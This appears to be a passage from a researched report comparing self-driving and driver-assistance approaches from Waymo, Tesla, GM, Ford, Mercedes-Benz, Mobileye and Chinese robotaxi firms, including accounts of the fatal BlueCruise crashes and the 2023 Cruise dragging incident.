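Waymo also assesses how often its cars will block traffic, whether they obey the rules of the road, and how they behave around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Other criteria deal with rare situations that could cause severe injuries, equipment faults, cyberattacks and known bugs. The last criterion covers monitoring after release, when staff can suspend all or part of the service.

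The specialist responsible for each method reports its results to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them once the results are known. It can also approve a release with limits on the fleet's mileage, both in total and in each city.

These limits matter because no test will find every fault. If a new version had an undiscovered fault that caused one serious crash every million miles, a fleet driving six million miles a week would have about six such crashes in the first week. If Waymo restricted the new version to 2% of those miles, the first crash would happen after about eight weeks on average, and staff might well notice milder signs of the fault before then.

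The board has to use its judgement to combine the twelve results because, according to Favarò and colleagues, adding up all the risks numerically is not yet possible. They also leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo measures but not how badly a release would have to do to fail. Waymo (2025) hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to audit its safety case, the structured argument that its process works. Such an audit can confirm that a company follows a sensible process without settling whether its targets are strict enough. In November 2026, Waymo suspended freeway driving, which must have passed its review.

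### What remote staff do

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a request to a remote employee. Waymo described this system in a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), which was investigating the industry's use of such staff. The employee might check whether a passenger has left the car, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the suggestion. Staff do not watch cars continuously, and Waymo says they cannot steer them. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, which nobody had used outside training. Tesla's remote operators, by contrast, may drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

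About 70 people were on duty at any time, half of them in the United States and half in the Philippines, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. Waymo refused to disclose how often cars request help, as did the six other firms Markey asked, but its staffing limits how much help the cars could receive. Seventy people working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the staff were never idle, they could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride. That is too little time to drive the cars, but enough to help with a difficult moment on every trip.

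Waymo says that its staff advise the cars and that the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. But some cars waited for staff during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first and, as Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission, they wait for the reply. With traffic lights out across nearly a third of the city, requests overwhelmed the staff at about 5 pm, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service an hour later. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area that day, though some had other causes, such as congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops.

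The power cut is also an example of what Waymo calls a false summit. A person supervising the car would have driven through each dark junction without much thought, and the engineers might never have discovered that hundreds of cars could request help at the same time. They have since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power.

Remote advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote employee gave it incorrect information. The car can reject advice, but it is least able to do so in this kind of case, because it requests help when it cannot interpret a scene with confidence and so may have little basis for recognising a bad answer.

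The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that these employees are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they don't operate the controls (Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*). That seems fair when a car will not move without permission. As with Tesla's Cybercabs, such help does not by itself rule out Level 4, and Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over even if they lose the connection. But a car that waits in the middle of a junction gives some reason to doubt this ability.

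### 4,488 cars

The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, about 50% more than Waymo had in February. Waymo's vehicles serve 15 cities, but the services vary greatly in size. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's September estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver. The Las Vegas service area is just 24 square miles.

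Waymo reached 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026 and still reported "over half a million" in mid-November, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting service. Its driverless mileage grew much faster, from about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. Many of the extra miles are empty, though some may be longer trips or testing. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the state regulator's data to show that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. The same data show 1.53 million rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, so most of Waymo's rides are in California.

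Waymo (2025) said it was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It will almost certainly miss that target, and FutureSearch's central forecast for the next announcement is 650,000 a week.

Waymo's vehicles are still expensive. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that each Jaguar I-Pace costs Waymo about $200,000 and its successor, the Ojai, about $125,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*. The Ojai's base vehicle, made by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, reportedly costs $38,000, about half as much as the Jaguar. Waymo says its sixth-generation equipment costs less than $20,000 per car, under half the price of the previous set, New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) reports. The base vehicle and equipment account for less than half of Morgan Stanley's estimate for the Ojai, so the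 rest of the conversion into a robotaxi must be expensive too. Waymo has also barely begun to see these savings, since only about 300 Ojais were in commercial service in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

Tesla's Cybercab sells for about $30,000, but its price advantage over Waymo's cars looks smaller when spread over a car's working life. Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 16 per car per day. At that rate, a car would give some 29,000 rides in five years. Its purchase cost per ride would be roughly $7 for a Jaguar, $4 for an Ojai and $1 for a $30,000 car. The $3 difference between the Ojai and the $30,000 car would matter a great deal in a price war, but it would not make Waymo's approach unworkable. Waymo can also afford to wait for cheaper cars, since it raised $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126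 billion, according to Sherwood News.

### Who gains from Waymo's standards

Waymo's January 2026 filing to the California regulator supports Axios' point that Waymo's standards favour its own head start. Waymo argued that a requirement to attest to 30 days of on-road experience "makes sense for new entrants" but should not apply when an established operator expands. It also wanted to stop services that use Level 2 cars from calling themselves "robotaxi" or "self-driving", which would have affected Tesla's Bay Area service, where humans drive the cars. It opposed new rules on disclosing changes to operating conditions.

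Waymo also has a reputation to protect. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) linked public anger over cars that had killed pets to the company's decision to describe its architecture.

None of this makes the standards wrong. A firm with a long driverless record has shown more than a newcomer, and SAE International also advises against calling a supervised car self-driving. Any firm with enough money and skilled engineers can build a closed-loop simulator, an automated critic and a separate check on each path. But a firm can get driverless experience only by removing the driver, and Waymo had no such experience when it did so in 2017. Waymo can reasonably argue that a new operator should begin with a few cars in a small area, but not that a lack of driverless miles should keep a rival off the road.

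Favarò and colleagues want the industry and regulators to eventually agree on minimum benchmarks. Waymo could make that easier by publishing its own targets and how often its cars request help. It currently treats the request rate as a trade secret, so neither regulators nor rivals can use it to judge how independent a driverless car should be.

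## The case for limited driver assistance from General Motors, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Mobileye

Google decided to remove the driver because commuters using its driver-assistance system did not pay attention. General Motors (GM) and Ford sell systems much like the one Google abandoned, but they restrict hands-free driving to mapped roads and use a camera to check where the driver is looking.

These limits keep the software out of situations it can't handle. Cadillac's *Super Cruise*, a guide for owners of GM's system, warns that the car will not brake for red lights or stop signs and will not detect vehicles crossing its path. These weaknesses rarely matter on a highway with ramps instead of junctions. By confining the system to such roads, GM can give buyers help with long, dull drives while preventing the crashes these weaknesses could cause at junctions. It can add roads as its maps and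 software improve.

Limits built into the car also work when drivers haven't read the manual. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, recommended such limits to six carmakers after the fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two Ford crashes that killed three people, calls Ford's road restrictions "a beneficial safety implementation", but it also contains the strongest evidence that such restrictions are not enough.

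### Super Cruise and BlueCruise

GM launched Super Cruise in 2017 on one Cadillac model and took several years to extend it to Chevrolet and GMC, according to Motor1's *GM Super Cruise Just Reached A Major Milestone*. It first worked only on divided highways. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) says it now also works on some secondary roads with clear lane markings, though Cadillac's guide still mentions only roads separated from oncoming traffic.

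GM makes the maps with special lidar-equipped vehicles. A customer's car compares the map with what its sensors detect to determine which lane it is in and what markings to expect. If the car goes seven months without completing a map update, Super Cruise stops working.

Ford introduced its system, BlueCruise, in 2021 models. The table describes the version in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the model in both fatal crashes.

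| | Super Cruise | BlueCruise, hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped divided highways and some secondary roads | Mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps |
| Top speed | 85 mph | 80 mph |
| First alert when the driver looks away | A light bar on the steering wheel flashes green | After five seconds, a message behind the wheel, usually with a chime |
| Later alerts | The bar flashes red, with beeps or a vibrating seat, and then a voice prompt | Continuous sound and a vibration or similar signal |
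| If the driver still does not respond | The car stops in its lane and an adviser calls the driver | The car slows to about 6 mph or stops |
| Automatic emergency braking | Must be on | Driver can switch it off |

A driver who fails to take over when Super Cruise requires it cannot use the system again until they restart the car. Ford's alerts are easier to avoid. The first comes after the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds, in which time a car at 80 mph covers about 180 metres, and a glance back of just a fifth of a second resets the timer. Cadillac admits that Super Cruise can't determine whether a driver is awake, impaired or "properly focused on safe driving".

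Ford's road limits also apply only to hands-free driving. If the driver keeps a hand on the wheel, BlueCruise will steer on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph. A driver who accelerates past 80 mph on a mapped highway loses hands-free mode, but the car continues to steer.

### Drive Pilot and the market for Level 3

A carmaker can let the driver stop watching the road if the conditions are narrow enough. Mercedes-Benz did this with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Drive Pilot reached American buyers in late 2023 and was the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States.

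Carscoops reported that the driver could watch a film while Drive Pilot drove at up to 95 km/h in Germany or 60 km/h in the United States. The system worked only on mapped motorways in Germany and on some highways in California and Nevada. It also needed daylight, clear weather, readable lane markings and often a car in front, according to the Particle.news article *Mercedes-Benz Pauses Level 3 Drive Pilot, Refocuses on City-Capable Level 2 Assist*.

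Drivers had only a few seconds to respond to a takeover request from Drive Pilot, according to Heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*. If they didn't, the car came to a controlled stop with its hazard lights flashing, according to the blog Safe Self Drive. The system had to drive safely in the meantime. In eight seconds, the longest time in one of the studies that persuaded Google's engineers, a car travels about 130 metres at 60 km/h and 210 metres at 95 km/h, so low speed limits made the handover much easier.

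Safe Self Drive also reports that Mercedes-Benz assumed liability under Level 3. A carmaker that may have to pay for its system's mistakes has a reason to keep the system's operating limits narrow. It can extend a Level 2 system to difficult roads while the driver remains responsible for watching the road.

In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) announced an update that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including some construction zones. But in January 2026, the company dropped Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class, its flagship saloon. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. Safe Self Drive adds that Luminar, which made the lidar, had gone bankrupt.

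The S-Class now comes with a system that Mercedes-Benz calls "Level 2++", a label outside SAE's scale. For now, it replaces a product that let drivers look away from the road in a few places. Drivers must watch the road while using the new system, but they can use it in many more places. Heise reports that the company hopes to reach more customers with it. Mercedes-Benz is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and testing a driverless S-Class prototype in Abu Dhabi, according to WardsAuto.

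### Mobileye's rules for safe driving

Mobileye, Tesla's former supplier, proposed limits on how a car drives as well as where it drives. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argued that test mileage could never prove a driverless car safe enough. They assumed that human drivers cause about one death per million hours and that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1% of that distance.

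Even a billion-hour test might not distinguish a car that never causes a death from one that causes an average of one death per billion hours. The second car would have a better than one-in-three chance of completing the test without a death.

Mobileye therefore wanted to check perception and decision-making separately. For perception, it proposed at least two independent subsystems, using different kinds of sensors, to detect every object. If each missed a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours and their errors were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Engineers could realistically check each subsystem against roughly 100,000 hours of recordings. The calculation depends heavily on the errors being unrelated, but fog or an oddly shaped lorry might confuse both subsystems at once.

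Mobileye also proposed to build its HD maps from data that ordinary cars collect. The cars would upload compact descriptions of the road rather than full sensor recordings. Adding a city this way should cost much less than sending out special mapping vehicles, as GM does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues feared that driverless cars would remain a niche product if they were expensive and worked in only a few cities.

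For decisions, Mobileye wrote a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense principles into mathematics:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first principle requires a minimum following distance, d:

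d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time t to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate a until then. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car may brake at any rate up to B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

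Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25, or about 55 metres. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond would need about 100 metres.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never run into the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to these distance rules, including the version for cars driving towards each other.

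The choice of B trades safety against traffic flow. If B is too low, some cars will brake harder than the formula allows for. If it is very high, the car must treat everything ahead as stationary, which in this example would double the gap to 111 metres. Mobileye wanted regulators to help set such values because they determine what a driver may reasonably assume about other people.

RSS also lets a car assume that the vehicle in front is keeping its own safe distance. This can fail if that vehicle swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car. The car behind may then have little more than 55 metres when it needs 111. It must still brake, and swerve if it can, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it may crash with nobody clearly responsible under the rules. The proof also assumes the car has detected the obstacle.

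### The BlueCruise crashes

Shortly before both fatal BlueCruise crashes, a vehicle ahead of the Ford swerved to avoid a stationary car. Neither the drivers nor their cars braked, although the NTSB concluded that in each case an attentive driver would have had time to react.

The first crash happened in San Antonio on the evening of 24 February 2024. The Ford, travelling at almost 75 mph, hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been looking at the central screen, probably for navigation. BlueCruise alerted him twice in the last 30 seconds to look at the road. He glanced up three times in the final five seconds, for a total of one second. These glances kept resetting the timer, so the system classified him as attentive. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European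 crash-testing programme, already requires top-rated cars to detect when a driver has looked away for 10 out of 30 seconds.

A week later in Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The Ford's driver had been drinking. The camera recorded her looking through the windscreen, but its last image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators put a test driver in the same position, the system consistently recorded looking at the phone as looking at the road.

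Ford's cruise control was part of the problem. According to the NTSB, above 65 mph it does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph. Ford's engineers chose this deliberately because, at long range, the sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing is also dangerous. But hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph on mapped highways, where people drive fast. Limiting it to these roads keeps it away from junctions but allows it at speeds where the cruise control does not slow down for stopped cars. The owner's manual did not mention this limitation.

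Automatic emergency braking, which is separate from cruise control, was on in both cars. GM's requirement to keep it on would have made no difference, because Ford's system did not detect a hazard with enough confidence to brake. A federal standard due in September 2029 will require new cars to brake for stationary vehicles at these speeds, though not necessarily to avoid hitting them. The NTSB calculated that braking 45 metres before the Honda could have cut the impact speed in San Antonio from 74 to 39 mph. One study it cites puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

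Ford said the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. It can also fairly say that a drunk driver at 72 mph in a work zone might have crashed without BlueCruise. This defence is weaker for San Antonio, where the driver was sober and the system misjudged his attention, which Ford had fitted the camera to check. The NTSB asked Ford to detect repeated short glances away and phones in the driver's line of sight, and to set stricter speed limits. According to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, the board found that even the newest version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes.

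NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened its own investigation in April 2024 and moved it to a more detailed stage in January 2025. The investigation covers about 129,000 Mach-Es. NHTSA found two other frontal collisions involving BlueCruise cars and many complaints that Ford's cruise control had failed to slow for stopped or slow vehicles. After the NTSB's decision in March 2026, NHTSA still had three BlueCruise investigations pending, Shepardson reported.

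### Safer miles or fewer miles

GM's customers had driven a billion miles hands-free with Super Cruise by April 2026, according to GM (2026). They drove nearly half of those miles in the previous year, when an average of about 600,000 cars had the system. That is roughly 800 miles per car, or 6% of what an average American drives in a year. Only 30–40% of owners keep paying for Super Cruise after the three prepaid years. Tesla's customers had driven more than six billion miles on FSD (Supervised) by October 2025, although its city-street version reached its first testers three years after Super Cruise went on sale.

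So the limits probably reduce use, although price and taste must also play a part. Lower use could itself improve safety. An IIHS comparison of Nissan and BMW models, cited by the NTSB, found that cars with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. Restricting supervised automation to a small share of miles prevents some crashes if the automation makes driving slightly more dangerous, but leads to more deaths if it makes driving safer.

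Crash reports aren't enough to settle which is true. Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, and Ford reported 35. But most of Tesla's reports came from data the cars sent automatically, while Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum. GM publishes its hands-free mileage, but a fair test would also need a count of all crashes over those miles and a comparison with manual driving on the same roads.

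The best argument for road limits is therefore an engineering one. A system that can't detect crossing traffic should not allow hands-free driving where traffic crosses, and a map can enforce that rule more reliably than a warning in a manual. By the same reasoning, Ford should not allow hands-free driving at speeds where the car won't slow for a stationary vehicle, unless another system can reliably slow it. That limit would make BlueCruise much less useful on American highways, at least until the sensors improve.

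The carmakers are instead trying to make their systems more capable. GM plans to let drivers look away from the road starting in 2028, first in an electric Cadillac. It began testing the technology on highways in March 2026. The company calls Super Cruise the "cornerstone" of its route to autonomy and uses customers' driving data to improve its software, much as Tesla does. Ford also plans its first eyes-off system for 2028, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). Drive Pilot's failure suggests that such systems will need to work at normal highway speeds to attract many buyers, and at those speeds they will have to detect stopped cars without a driver's help.

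## What other firms adopted from Tesla and Waymo, and who gave up

GM improves Super Cruise with data from customers' cars, and Mercedes-Benz is bringing driver assistance to city streets. Tesla did both years earlier. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service, and firms in Asia and Europe now run or test similar ones. Some of these changes might have happened without Tesla and Waymo, because chips, cameras and neural networks improved greatly over the same period, and any carmaker could buy them.

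A firm that did something after Tesla or Waymo did not necessarily copy them. The case for influence is stronger if the firm's managers said they were following a rival, or if the firm made the same choice when the technology did not require it. The case is weaker if someone else had the idea first.

| Change | Earlier practice | Early movers | Adoption elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central computers with software updates | Dozens of separate computers, which dealers updated | Tesla, 2012 | Ford from 2021, Volkswagen's venture with Rivian in 2024 |
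| Assistance on city streets | Assistance mainly on motorways | Tesla, test version in October 2020 | XPeng in 2022, BYD's dearer versions in 2025, Mercedes-Benz in California in December 2026 |
| Data from customers' cars | Data from test fleets | Tesla and Mobileye, by about 2016 | GM, for Super Cruise |
| End-to-end learning | Separate programs and hand-written rules | Researchers from the 1980s, Tesla in customers' cars by early 2024 | XPeng in 2024 |
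| Paid robotaxi service | Taxis with human drivers | Waymo, with staff at the wheel in 2018 and without in 2020 | Cruise and Baidu in 2022, Tesla in 2025 |

### Software updates and customers' data

In 2012 a typical new car contained dozens of small computers, such as one for the brakes and another for the windows. Different suppliers made them and wrote their code, so the carmaker could not easily change how the car behaved after selling it. Tesla's Model S, launched that year, received new software over a mobile connection.

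Smartphones alone don't seem to explain the change. By 2012 they had made the necessary chips cheap and got people used to overnight updates, but most established carmakers, which could buy the same chips, spent much of the next decade using them only for maps and entertainment. They had built their cars around suppliers' code, and changing that meant redesigning the electronics. Volkswagen eventually agreed to put up to $5.8 billion into a venture with Rivian, an American electric carmaker, to get simpler electronics and matching software.

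Herbert Diess, then Volkswagen's chief executive, wrote in an internal message that leaked in 2020 that Tesla's assistance systems worried him most. He wrote that half a million Teslas were continuously collecting data and that their owners got improvements every two weeks, which no other carmaker could match.

Tesla has a weaker claim to the idea of collecting data from customers. Mobileye, which supplied many carmakers, was working at about the same time on maps built from data collected by ordinary cars. Tesla went further by collecting video to train its driving software.

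### XPeng drops lidar and BYD keeps it

XPeng, a Chinese electric carmaker, has come closest to Tesla's approach. It launched driver assistance on city streets in Guangzhou in September 2022, about two years after Tesla's first testers got a similar system. Unlike Tesla's, XPeng's system at first used lidar and HD maps.

In October 2024 XPeng also changed its method. Its new P7+ saloon had no lidar, TechNode (2024) reported, and relied on cameras with a new kind of image sensor that better handles scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. The system also did without HD maps, according to TechRadar's *X-Peng EV flaunts new AI-powered autonomous driving powers*, which described "a lot of Tesla's thinking" in it. That comparison is the reviewer's, and XPeng had its own reason to drop lidar. It had told investors that the model would cost 25% less to make, and removing lidar is an obvious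 way to cut that cost.

In February 2025 BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, announced that its God's Eye assistance system would come with 21 models at first, including the Seagull, which costs 69,800 yuan (under $10,000). Yicai Global's *China's BYD to Equip Its New God's Eye Self-Driving System* describes a version with three lidars for the luxury Yangwang brand, a version with one lidar for other expensive models, and a cheapest version with none. BYD therefore seems to consider lidar worth having when the price of the car allows it.

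BYD charges nothing extra for God's Eye. Even the basic version can overtake and take exits on motorways, a feature that would cost at least $99 a month in a Tesla, according to newmobility.news' *BYD to equip all its cars with ‘God’s Eye’ advanced driver aid* (2025). BYD reserved assistance on city streets for higher versions. The day after the announcement, XPeng's shares fell 9% and Geely's fell 10%, Fortune (2025) reported, presumably because investors doubted that these firms could keep charging for something BYD included. BYD has since fitted the system to nearly three million cars, according to Tarantas News' *BYD's God's Eye Driver Assistance System Now Available Across Lineup*.

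Newmobility.news, like much of the Chinese industry, calls the motorway feature "Navigate-on-Autopilot", or NOA, a name Tesla introduced in 2018. The shared name is a small but telling sign of Tesla's influence, because cheap chips may explain how BYD could put the feature in a $10,000 car but not why the industry uses Tesla's name for it.

### Who started end-to-end learning

Others used end-to-end learning before Tesla did. In the late 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a van from camera images. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, did something similar in 2016 with a much larger network, and the British start-up Wayve, founded in 2017, built its business on the method. Tesla's contribution was to put such a network into a very large number of customers' cars.

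XPeng, which followed within months, calls itself the first Chinese carmaker to mass-produce vehicles with large end-to-end models. Its second-generation system, VLA 2.0, is a vision-language-action model. Such models usually convert camera images into something like a verbal description before choosing an action. XPeng's version skips that step and converts images directly into driving commands, as Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car* (2025) explains.

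XPeng trained VLA 2.0 on nearly 100 million video clips without hand labeling, and equates them to 65,000 years of human driving. At the average American's 13,500 miles a year, that would be about 880 million miles, or nearly nine miles per clip, which is far longer than a normal training clip. The comparison makes sense only if XPeng selected unusual moments, as Tesla does with its triggers, and estimated how long a driver would take to encounter that many.

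XPeng also runs the model on its own chip, the Turing. Nvidia sells chips for the same purpose, but XPeng chose to design one, as Tesla had in 2019.

General progress in AI still explains most of the move to end-to-end learning better than imitation of Tesla does. Axios names Wayve and the Canadian firm Waabi alongside Tesla as developers of such systems. Even Waymo, Tesla's main critic and so an unlikely imitator, has moved some way in the same direction, from many small models to a few large ones, which Thirumalai called "riding the AI wave".

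A carmaker can now also buy a learned driving system instead of developing one. Volkswagen will be XPeng's first partner for VLA 2.0 in China, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng and Volkswagen partner for VLA 2.0 autonomous driving system debut*, with global deliveries due in 2027. If Tesla influenced XPeng, it will also have indirectly influenced Volkswagen's Chinese cars.

### Robotaxis in China

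Waymo began charging passengers in Phoenix in December 2018, with employees at the wheel. Pony.ai started its PonyPilot service in Guangzhou the same year, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Chinese firms therefore did not wait for Waymo to prove that the business worked, but they knew Waymo's project well. Lou Tiancheng, one of Pony.ai's two founders, worked on Google's self-driving car before he joined Baidu, the Chinese search company.

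Robotaxis brought in only 13.1% of Pony.ai's revenue in 2022 and 9.7% in 2024, when self-driving lorries brought in more than five times as much. In 2023 Pony.ai set up a business to sell driver assistance to carmakers, hoping to earn money from technology it had developed for driverless cars. It gave this up in the third quarter of 2024, partly because its partners' models never reached large-scale production. Tesla, by contrast, could fund its research by selling driver assistance because it already sold the cars.

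Pony.ai, by contrast, was expanding in the third quarter of 2026. Robotaxis brought in about 40% of its revenue that quarter, according to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and fare revenue rose nearly 400% from the year before. It wants 3,500 robotaxis by the end of the year, up from 2,768 in September. Its service area in Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 square kilometres, nearly nine times the size of San Francisco. In September it started carrying invited passengers with nobody at the wheel in Zagreb. It still made an operating loss of $68.7 million for the quarter, on revenue of $44.6 million.

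Like Waymo, Pony.ai trains its software through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation. The company argues that copying human drivers teaches the software basic skills but cannot take it beyond what people do. Waymo's reasoning is similar, but reinforcement learning is so widespread in AI that Pony.ai could have reached this view on its own.

Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). It drove about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter, or about 1.6 million miles a week. Waymo was driving 3.9 million miles a week by the second quarter, all of them driverless, whereas Baidu's figure covers all its automated driving. Apollo Go doubled its fleet in Dubai during the quarter and is testing in London with Uber and Lyft.

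WeRide, the third large Chinese operator, had more than 1,800 vehicles in July. It earned nearly 46% of its third-quarter revenue outside China, according to Eastmoney's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). It sells driver assistance, a business Pony.ai left, and is also losing money.

XPeng is trying to combine the two American approaches. Its robotaxi uses only cameras and runs the same VLA 2.0 software as its private cars. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* gives 2027 as the target for a fully driverless service. By August the robotaxi had completed more than 2,000 rides on public roads, all for internal customers, CleanTechnica (2026) reported. Tesla was much further along when it opened in Austin with no one in the driver's seat, but a second carmaker is now trying to make a driverless taxi out of the cars it sells to customers.

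### Uber and Ford decide to let others build it

Several American firms that tried to match Waymo stopped before they had a business. Uber, whose test car had killed a pedestrian in 2018, sold its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020. The deal valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion a year earlier, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). Chapman and Hull (2020) reported in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake.

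Uber stopped developing its own driverless taxis and now offers other firms' on its network, including Motional's in Las Vegas. This was probably the sensible business from the start, because Uber owns the app customers use but few vehicles.

In October 2022, Ford withdrew from Argo AI, a start-up developing Level 4 software, and decided to spend its money on driver assistance instead. Ford had promised Argo $1 billion in 2017, and Volkswagen had joined as an equal partner in 2020. Volkswagen also withdrew, and Argo closed. Fortune (2022) reported that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable driverless vehicles at scale were "a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself.

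Ford told investors that the industry had spent an estimated $100 billion or more on Level 4 without anyone finding a profitable business model at scale, according to MarketBeat's *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. Its finance chief, John Lawler, said it would take billions more to put robotaxis on the street, with no clear date for a return (CBS News' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*). Four years later Waymo gives half a million paid rides a week, so Ford was too pessimistic about the technology. It may still have been right about its own finances, since Pony.ai and WeRide are losing money even with thousands of cars on the road.

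### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, which GM bought in 2016, was Waymo's closest American rival. It started driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for them in June 2022. Its decline began with a crash that a human driver caused.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan were crossing Market Street side by side. A woman crossing ahead of them against the signal had paused in the Nissan's lane. Cruise (2024) later filed two reports it had commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent reconstructed the rest of the incident from the Cruise car's data.

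| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car hit the woman | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking. The Cruise car, in the next lane at about 18 mph, has tracked both but does not predict that either will enter its lane |
| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to steer and brake |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
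| 1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch between its wheels and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph |

The Nissan's driver fled. Firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free the woman from under the Cruise car.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision. This seems inconsistent with Exponent's own timings. The car covered roughly 23 metres in those 2.9 seconds. With a one-second delay and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 13 metres. It kept going because the software had no basis for predicting that the woman would be in its lane, and many human drivers might have made the same mistake.

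Exponent was much more critical of what the car did afterwards. An attentive person would have known that they had hit something and would not have moved the car. The Cruise car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over after a side impact. Its collision system relied on lidar tracking, and just before the impact the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. One of the cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not recognise them as a person.

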